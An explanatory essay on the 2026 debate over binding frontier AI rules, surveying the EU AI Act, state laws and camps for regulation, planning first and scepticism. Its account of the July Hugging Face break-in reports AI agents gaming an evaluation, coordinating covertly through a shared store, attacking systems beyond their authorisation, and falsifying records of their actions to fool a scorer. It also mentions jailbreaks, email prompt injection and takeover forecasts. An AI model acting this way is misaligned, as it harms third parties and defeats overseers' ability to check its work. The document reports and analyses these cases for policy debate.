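# Regulating Frontier AI to Prevent Catastrophe, or Planning First: The Two Camps and Their Arguments

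## What the two camps disagree about

Frontier AI regulation means the laws, executive orders and voluntary agreements that govern how companies build, test and release the most capable AI systems. It became a serious political question in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and is still disputed. Some people want binding rules on developers before one of these systems contributes to a catastrophe, while others think such rules would do more harm than good. An intermediate proposal is to prepare by building up expertise and deciding in advance what government will do if AI reaches certain levels of ability, while keeping today's burdens light. As of December 2026, the European Union and California have binding rules in force, New York and Illinois have passed laws that start to apply in 2027, and the US federal government relies mostly on voluntary arrangements.

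### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which only a handful of companies build. Definitions differ on whether a system must be potentially dangerous to count, and this matters for lawmaking. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, defines a frontier model as a highly capable model that could have abilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, counts any general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones now in existence. A law using the first definition would apply only after someone had identified the danger, while a law using the second would cover the most advanced models whether or not they were dangerous.

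Catastrophic harm, as the term is used here, is harm on the scale of mass death, the crippling of vital services or lasting loss of human control over AI. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has a legal version, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. A "catastrophic risk" there is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

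- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form does not count. Fifty casualties is far fewer than most people picture when they hear "catastrophe", so in that respect the statute covers more than the harms that prompted it. European law is broader still. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale risks that developers of the most advanced models must address.

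A rule also needs a trigger, which can be a compute threshold or a capability threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, above which a model falls under the rule. It is measured in arithmetic operations, counted over the whole of training. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including later fine-tuning. The EU's threshold for its heaviest duties is ten times lower, at 10²⁵. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give real help in building a biological weapon, at which a new safeguard or rule applies.

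Compute is an attractive measure because a company can know the figure before it starts training, whereas it can learn what a model can do only by testing it. But the figure is a weak guide to danger. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk", because developers can arrange their training to stay under the threshold, and better algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount of compute. The choice of threshold also affects who falls under the law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites Epoch AI's estimates as of May 2026, which put three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The count of three is probably too low, since it rests on outside estimates and all three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5)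 date from 2025. Even so, a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover many more models than one of 10²⁶.

In practice, the two kinds of threshold serve different purposes. SB 53 uses compute to determine which developers it covers and capability to determine what they must do. Each developer sets its own capability thresholds in a document it must publish.

The last distinction is timing. Some rules require developers to test their models, secure them and report what they find before anything has gone wrong. Liability applies afterwards, when a court makes someone pay for harm done. For example, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a cyberattack in July. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint describes about 700 autonomous AI agents attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over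 roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27.

Bonta is suing under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the competition law, any profits from the violations, and court orders to stop the practices. Those orders would bind OpenAI in future, which somewhat blurs the line between "before" and "after", but the case began with an attack that had already happened.

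SB 53, the law written for frontier AI, might barely apply to an intrusion that hurts nobody. Its list of reportable "critical safety incidents" includes loss of control only where it causes death or bodily injury. The intrusion would have to qualify another way, most plausibly as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

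### The positions

Defensive regulation here means binding rules on frontier developers meant to stop catastrophic harm before it happens. The regulation camp wants these rules now because its members believe that a rule written after a catastrophe comes too late. They range from people who would be content with mandatory testing to people who want development paused. Sceptics of regulation hold that new rules on frontier development would be useless or harmful, because they would slow a valuable technology, aim at the wrong target or hand an advantage to foreign rivals. Many sceptics do want law to govern what people use AI for. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) describes this as a default of applying existing laws sector by sector. Supporters of planning first accept that strict rules may become necessary but doubt that anyone can write good ones yet. They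 want government to gather information, hire people who understand the systems, and write down what it will do at which point, so that it can act quickly when action is needed.

A legislature can combine defensive regulation with planning first. It can require incident reports this year and, in the same act, set out what must follow if a model passes a stated capability threshold. SB 53 already does a little of both. It imposes duties now, and it requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". Its preamble states that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". But a legislature cannot both impose strict burdens now and hold them back. The two camps therefore disagree about the strictest measures, above all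 the power to stop a release or a training run, and about how much evidence should come first.

### How the law reached its present state

In 2023 even OpenAI was openly advocating licences for powerful models, according to CSIS. That year EU negotiators rushed to add general-purpose models to their draft AI Act, and governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. Anderljung and colleagues set out what a regulatory regime would need: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting to show regulators what developers were doing, and a way to enforce compliance, possibly including licences. President Biden's executive order of that year required companies to share safety test results with the government, though CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, describes it as light-touch and largely reliant on voluntary commitments. President Trump revoked the order on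 his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the state laws still use its compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

California made the first attempt at tougher regulation with Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to switch off models they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held developers liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have imposed duties on the operators of computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message*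 (2024) that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous.

A year later, on September 29, 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents as the milder successor. The law firm Alston & Bird confirms that it took effect on January 1, 2026. The act requires each large developer (one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue) to write, publish and follow its own safety standard, but doesn't set one itself. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses only in-house. It must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority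 within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. In July 2025 the bill's drafters added a requirement to hire outside evaluators, but they later removed it, and a developer now only has to disclose how much it used them.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, RAISE still differs from California's law by requiring incident reports within 72 hours, giving an office in the state's Department of Financial Services power to make further rules, and offering no protection for whistleblowers. RAISE does not apply until January 1, 2027.

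In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law, and it restored a requirement that California had dropped, a yearly audit by an independent third party. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out that neither California nor New York requires such an audit, and they see the act as one more piece in a patchwork of state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that the three laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. The second view seems right about the core duties, judging by the California and New York texts. Companies will still have to track different deadlines and, from 2028, the Illinois audit.

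Europe went further with the AI Act, which was enacted in June 2024 and has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers of the largest models must evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Nobody could enforce these duties until August 2, 2026, when the European AI Office gained the power to demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Office has said that it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", so its formal powers may be a poor guide to how it will act. The EU has postponed its separate rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but it left the duties for developers of the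 largest models unchanged.

The federal government spent 2025 trying to remove state AI rules, and an executive order that December set up a task force to challenge them in court. Attitudes in Washington changed after April 2026, when Anthropic gave a limited release to its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails.

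The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their ability in cyber operations. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to do so.

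The newest development is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI in general), which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The one-page accord sets out four layers of checks on each company, among them evaluation by outsiders and independent oversight at board level, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally binding, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

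| Law or accord | Does it bind companies? | Position in December 2026 | What it asks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the largest models | Yes; fines up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force and enforceable; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 | Evaluate the model, reduce large-scale risks, report incidents, keep it secure | Wilson Sonsini |
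| California SB 53 | Yes; up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, report incidents | Davis Polk |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes; up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Signed; applies from January 2027 | Much the same as California, with faster incident reports | Davis Polk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Signed; applies from January 2027, framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit | Davis Wright Tremaine |
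| US executive order, June 2026 | No | In operation; framework unpublished as of September | Offer the government early access to models with strong cyber abilities | White House |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | Signed by six companies | Set up internal controls, outside evaluation and board oversight | Basu |

### How the camps have moved

Anthropic has changed its position the most. In 2025 it offered legislators a model framework built around disclosure. The framework contained no security requirements, and CSIS ranks it among the lightest of the nine schemes it compared. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking for binding law, including a government agency able to block a training run. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, a financial analyst's newsletter, describes this as close to a licence to train. OpenAI held roughly the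 same position on licensing in 2023.

OpenAI's position has since shifted. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, says government should first learn how frontier abilities are developing and whether the changing risks warrant further safeguards. This is in effect a planning-first position. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Parekh, they did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

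Sceptics have shifted too, though less. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, still wrote in spring 2026 that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America". The administration he advises nonetheless tests models before release, and its accord leaves room for future "laws or regulations". Sacks presented the accord as companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". Outside government, Lorica thinks the odds of an AI catastrophe are fairly low and is wary of new regulation, but would support three measures that would have sounded like the other camp's in 2024: concrete security requirements for training, mandatory reports of serious incidents inside the labs, and outside evaluators with real access to unreleased models.

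Few people now object to developers writing down their safety practices or to outsiders checking them, although they disagree about whether the law should require either. The open question is whether a public authority should be able to order a company to stop. In Europe, the AI Office has some power to do this once a model is on the market. American state laws rely on publication, reports and fines. The federal government has forced frontier models out of use only once, in June 2026, and it had to use export control powers to do so.

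## The case for binding rules now

People who want a public authority to be able to stop an AI company usually argue in five steps:

1. Some of the harm that frontier AI could do is permanent.
2. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, are hard to guard once a model is in use, and spread fast.
3. Competition stops any one company from holding back.
4. Voluntary promises therefore fail when they matter most.
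5. Binding rules can change this.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in 2023, was the first full statement of the case. Events in 2026 have added a good deal of evidence for the argument's second and fourth steps, but the fifth is still the least tested.

### Permanent harm

Societies mostly make new products safe by trial and error. A product hurts people, courts award damages, regulators tighten the standards and the next version is safer. This works only if people can still correct the error. The regulation camp thinks frontier AI could make correction impossible, for example by helping someone release an engineered disease or by escaping human control for good.

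Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback and later led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the chance of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within a year was more like 10% than 1%. He thought the chance was significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. These figures are one expert's judgement, and there are no past cases to check them against.

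Critics object to that lack of a record. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), a chartered engineer who blogs as prof serious accepts safety codes and even criminal penalties in engineering, but only for failures that have "a credible technical basis". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without being autonomous agents, and reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. If they are right, AI should fail in ways that societies have coped with before.

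The camp answers that a technical basis now exists. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, admits that the July attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries about a more capable group of agents that behaves just as badly. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But this is an extrapolation, and people could repair even a disaster on that scale, so the claim about permanent harm still depends on what later systems might do.

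### Surprise, misuse and spread

Developers do not fully know what their models can do. According to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular abilities, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, sometimes improve suddenly. A general-purpose model also has too many possible uses for anyone to test them all. Models gain further abilities after release, when customers train them on their own data or connect them to new tools. Users discovered that simply telling a model to reason step by step could improve its answers significantly.

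The paper notes that researchers dispute whether abilities really emerge suddenly. If they emerge gradually, developers might be able to forecast them and regulators might be able to wait. But the regulation camp's argument requires only the weaker claim that developers sometimes miss an ability until someone else finds it, and users' discoveries after release support that claim.

Models are also hard to guard. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but determined users find wordings that get around the training. Attackers can also hide instructions in ordinary material, such as an email with text that looks harmless to its recipient but directs an AI assistant to send out private data. Almost any safeguard that blocks bad uses also blocks some good ones, and some dangerous abilities might do more good than harm. The paper grants that finding software flaws automatically could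 help defenders more than attackers, provided that defenders find and fix the flaws first. That condition is a reason for some control over when a model is released and who gets it first.

Models can also spread quickly once they are trained. Training a leading model in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, but running a finished one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build it. When Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, users posted the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on several websites within a week. Researchers at Stanford then used LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600. The paper notes that its examples are not necessarily typical and that some were harmless or useful. It also calls the open release of models a potentially important public good, because it lets academics study them and hold developers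 to account. For the most dangerous models, it suggests delaying release, much as security researchers keep quiet about a flaw until the manufacturer has fixed it.

A delay of a year or two is worth something if defenders use the time, even if everyone gets the ability in the end. Otherwise, as a sceptic can argue, it is worth very little.

If the three difficulties are real, they weaken the case for regulating AI sector by sector, as the sceptics prefer. Rules for hospitals and banks bind only those institutions, and criminals will ignore them. Rules also need to apply before a model is released, because thieves can steal it earlier. This is why Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules to cover development as well as use.

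### Competition and voluntary promises

A company that delays a model for safety bears most of the loss itself, in customers and perhaps staff, while everyone shares the benefit. Amodei calls the result a race to the bottom. Because he runs one of the competing companies, he has an interest in the matter but is also well placed to understand the pressure.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) disputes the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. He proposes that a single company announce a stop to its capability research, define the stop to suit its own teams, and move people to alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) and to products. If rivals did not follow, it would resume the research. The company would lose much less by pausing this way than by giving up, so the third step is too strong as usually stated. Competition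 puts a company that holds back at a disadvantage, but the company can still choose to do so.

One limit of Irving's plan is that the pause ends if the others carry on. He also doubts that companies would easily agree to a promise that depends on what rivals do. Keeping such a promise means acting on ambiguous evidence about rivals' strategies, which he says companies don't tend to do. A law would help because it could define a pause once for everybody and appoint someone to check compliance.

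Anthropic's own behaviour fits this argument. Without waiting for rivals, it has committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company with access like an employee's. That commitment does not by itself slow AI progress. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to act together on limiting the speed of progress, and he says some forms of coordination would need government support to be legal.

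It is easy for a company to promise to hold back a dangerous model while nobody has one. Keeping that promise is harder once the company has such a model and a rival is about to release something similar, which is the situation the promise was meant for. *Frontier AI Regulation* calls self-regulation an important first step that is unlikely to be enough. The paper's contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

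Defenders of voluntary arrangements can point to a fair amount of success. Companies have let the US government test models before release, and OpenAI let outsiders investigate its worst known failure. That investigation is the best available evidence for both sides.

### The July break-in

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) begins its account with a test in which OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym. In this benchmark, each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be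 broken into that way.

Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but they shared an internal software store, and some of them found that they could leave messages in it. About 1,200 agents joined in, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they had worked out how to compute the right code for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they assumed in their written reasoning that a scorer would read their records and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up any such check. Most of the 700 or so agents that went on to attack Hugging Face were apparently looking for information about how the scorer worked.

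Some of the agents' behaviour went beyond ordinary malfunction. The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." These reservations very rarely changed what the agents did, although at least one agent refused to take part. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the others. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions to try out a technique for fooling the scorer on a small scale. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the work, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

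The investigators could not read everything themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to search the transcripts. They found those agents error-prone and say they cannot rule out that the agents misled them. The overall numbers are fairly secure, but the findings about motive deserve more caution.

The timetable matters to the argument about voluntary promises at least as much as anything the agents wrote. According to Wijk and colleagues' reconstruction, agents first gained administrator access to the software store on June 26. Their traffic caused an outage on July 4, which set off a security investigation. OpenAI paused several evaluations, fixed the weakness it had found, replaced the store and approved a restart on July 7. By the next day agents were again exchanging messages. OpenAI's response to the warning was sensible as far as it went, but the company resumed within days. It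 is unknown whether competition affected how quickly it did so.

The break-in shows that danger can arise inside a company before it releases anything, and a law that applies only from release would not cover that danger. The incident does not show that AI products on sale would behave like this. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The others ran on a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had switched off its safeguards against hacking for the test. The investigators think those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

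Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, takes a much darker view. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. She now thinks that within about six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that later groups may hide well enough that nobody gets such a clear warning again. The percentage is a personal impression, and it is hard to say what would make up the rest.

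One reader of her essay asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on machines with no outside connections. Another suggested that the agents were merely trying very hard to finish their task, and that "rogue agency" was the wrong description.

The question about isolation strengthens the regulation camp's case more than it weakens it. If a simple precaution would have prevented the attack, and one of the world's richest AI companies did not take it, that is a good reason to make the precaution compulsory but a much weaker reason to stop training models. The camp also disputes that isolation would be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

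It made no difference to Hugging Face whether its attackers were rebellious or overzealous, but their motive may affect the remedy, since better training and better-designed tests might correct overzealousness.

The terms of the investigation also support the case for binding rules. OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions about the agents. The agreement didn't cover the company's safeguards, the full extent of the damage or its plans for putting things right, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that, while drafting, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. They also praise OpenAI, with some reason, because it extended a two-day visit to six and supplied more data when asked. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation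 of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, with a law compelling companies to submit once an incident is serious enough. This seems to me the best small argument for a binding rule, because OpenAI cooperated voluntarily, and the result was a detailed account of what the agents did with hardly any independent account of the company's own conduct.

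### The other incidents

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The cases show that the July incident was not isolated. They are little help in estimating how often agents misbehave, because the rate also depends on how many agents ran without trouble. They also don't show that OpenAI is worse than its rivals. Amodei writes that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A company that publishes its failures will look worse than one that doesn't, and requiring every developer to report them would remove that disadvantage.

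In a smaller Australian case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". According to a Reuters headline in the show notes to Ctrl-Alt-Speech's podcast episode *When The Chips Are Down* (November 2026), Australia will make reporting of AI breaches compulsory and create a regulator. The breach came nowhere near catastrophe, but it shows that a government can go months without knowing that an AI agent has entered one of its systems. This supports a duty to notify victims promptly, but has little bearing on whether to halt development.

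### Whether rules would change anything

Unlike a company's promise, a law could bind competitors too, so a company would lose less by being careful. It could also penalize broken commitments and give inspectors access without the company's consent. Amodei points to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees.

prof serious objects that rules founded on speculative harms entrench today's assumptions, protect established companies and obstruct the experiments that people need in order to understand the risks. He would rather invest in the technical capacity to notice harm and intervene quickly. As an objection to detailed technical standards this has force, since a standard written in 2023 would have had little to offer about 1,200 cooperating agents. It has less force against reporting and inspection. Officials cannot notice harm inside a company that doesn't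 have to let them in.

The camp has little evidence so far that regulation prevents frontier AI disasters. SB 53 was in force throughout the summer of 2026, and the July attack still happened. That is a weak test of regulation, because SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety standard, but nobody can yet point to a disaster that a law prevented. The case for the fifth step therefore rests on reasoning about incentives and comparisons with other industries.

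### Grace's asymmetry

Katja Grace, a researcher known for surveying AI experts about the future of their field, thinks the risk of badly made rules matters much less than people suppose. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of underregulation. She adds that bad rules will very often just slow things down by accident, which is a similarly small harm.

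The argument is easier to examine as arithmetic. Let *L* be the loss from a catastrophe, *C* the cost of a rule, and *d* the amount by which the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe. The rule is worth having if

*d* × *L* > *C*.

If a rule reduced Christiano's 10% probability of catastrophe to 9%, the reduction, *d*, would be 0.01. The rule would then be worth having if it cost less than a hundredth of *L*, the loss from the catastrophe. Grace argues that *L* is so large that even a clumsy rule should be worth having.

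*C* may not be small in ordinary terms. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a year's delay could lead to millions of deaths. That would still be a smaller loss than everyone's future, so Grace's comparison holds.

The argument is weaker on *d*, because Grace assumes that slowing down lowers the risk or, at worst, leaves it unchanged. When Senator Bernie Sanders quoted Dwarkesh Patel in a call for an immediate pause, Patel replied that "pausing right now would increase the risk of AI takeover". Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports Patel's question, "Pause to do what?", and one of his reasons for asking it, which is that computing hardware would keep accumulating during a halt. The danger is presumably that development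 would then restart with far more hardware and move faster than before. If a badly timed halt makes *d* negative, the enormous size of *L* counts against the halt.

A halt could also come too early politically. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, opens with the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A government that uses up its political support on an early pause may struggle to get another when the need is more obvious.

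Patel would support a pause if its purpose were to ensure that the AI systems about to speed up AI research are well monitored, reliably aligned and able to align their successors. Amodei, too, used to ask how the time gained by a pause would be used. He writes that slowing down to study alignment in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks today's models are worth studying, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

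Christiano favors acting early rather than waiting for the ideal moment. He expects slowing down in the middle of a rapid advance to be very damaging, because the companies' security is weak and someone might steal the systems or the methods for building them. On this view, companies should stop before they have anything so valuable to steal.

The other worry is that a halt might never end. Grace finds this baffling, though she allows that she may be missing something. She compares it to a person on fire refusing water for fear of never being warm again. If AI is as useful as its supporters say, people will want it back. That is plausible for a temporary pause, especially one with a stated purpose, because people can then tell when to lift it. It does not answer the worry about a ban meant to be permanent.

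### How much to stop

Supporters of regulation agree that rules are needed but disagree about nearly everything else. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, similarly describes the wider debate as a range of competing voices rather than a clash between two sides.

Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. He uses "pacing the frontier" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders confirm that they have done so, while training continues. His November proposals would let government block particular training runs, but he still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

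Christiano wants the companies to pause algorithmic progress, meaning the search for better methods of building and training AI, until they can protect their models and research secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes the condition more broadly, saying the pause should last until both security and alignment are ready. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. In the interview he addressed his request to the companies, so it is not itself a proposal for a law. Such a law would also be hard to enforce, because new ideas are harder for inspectors to find than huge data centres.

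*DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wants to pause frontier training. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. According to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group wants to gain time and show China that America is serious, then negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, the group would want America to resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

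Much of the disagreement between Lifland and Amodei is about how long alignment will take. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, and a country with a lead might be able to slow down that much on its own. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that a slowdown probably has to be international.

Sanders goes furthest, calling for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, which he describes as an artificial mind able to operate beyond human control. According to Tech Times UK, his proposed legislation would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years and aim to prevent superintelligence abroad as well as in the United States.

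On the panel with Hendrycks, the technology entrepreneur Max Hodak said that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". That looks exaggerated for a short pause, since only a handful of companies train frontier models and their data centres are hard to hide, but less so for a permanent ban. Better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller operations every year.

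## What the proposed rules would require

Most of the rules under consideration in 2026 would require developers to test their strongest models and report serious incidents, and would have an outsider check the test results. Few would impose a ban. The proposals differ on who decides what happens after a bad result, and on whether that decision covers only a model's release or also the training and research that come before it.

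### Testing without a veto

The blueprint that OpenAI published on June 2, 2026 is the lightest of the binding schemes. It depends on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests some models under voluntary agreements. Congress would first make CAISI permanent, fund it and let it hire specialists quickly. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before releasing them publicly. CAISI staff would measure what each model could do, test the safeguards and recommend changes.

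The company would still decide whether to release the model. CAISI's job is "not to approve or block deployments", according to the blueprint. The company would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed the legal deadline, even because it lacked staff or computers, the company could go ahead with the release without penalty.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) reviews each provision of the blueprint and concludes that the test would bind companies only as far as CAISI could keep up with their releases. If CAISI were understaffed, it would miss its deadlines, and the mandatory test would hardly differ from a voluntary one. Khan also points out that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although the duty to evaluate, the protection of whistleblowers and the liability provisions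 all depend on it. There is also no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. CAISI would have to develop the measurements later, with help from the companies it was evaluating, and this could take a long time. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

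The blueprint's reporting duty covers only critical incidents "involving deployed models". On a plain reading, it might not have applied to the July attack on Hugging Face, since nearly all the agents ran on an unreleased research model.

Even if a test cannot block a model's release, its results could still matter in court. A company that released a model against a published warning would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care. The blueprint keeps liability for severe harm and rejects blanket exemptions, but it covers this in only a couple of sentences. Khan thinks the whole scheme's effectiveness depends on someone turning those sentences into a workable standard.

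### Testing with a veto

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, asks for much more. He wants government to treat frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats aircraft. A qualified tester would examine each model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

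Until then Amodei had supported only disclosure laws, because nobody knew what form the risks would take. Anthropic's own voluntary policy had shown him that a rigid list of requirements could make companies spend most of their compliance effort on things that hardly mattered and leave out some of the biggest risks. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded him that the dangers were now definite enough to write rules for.

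The framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay explains how the veto might work:

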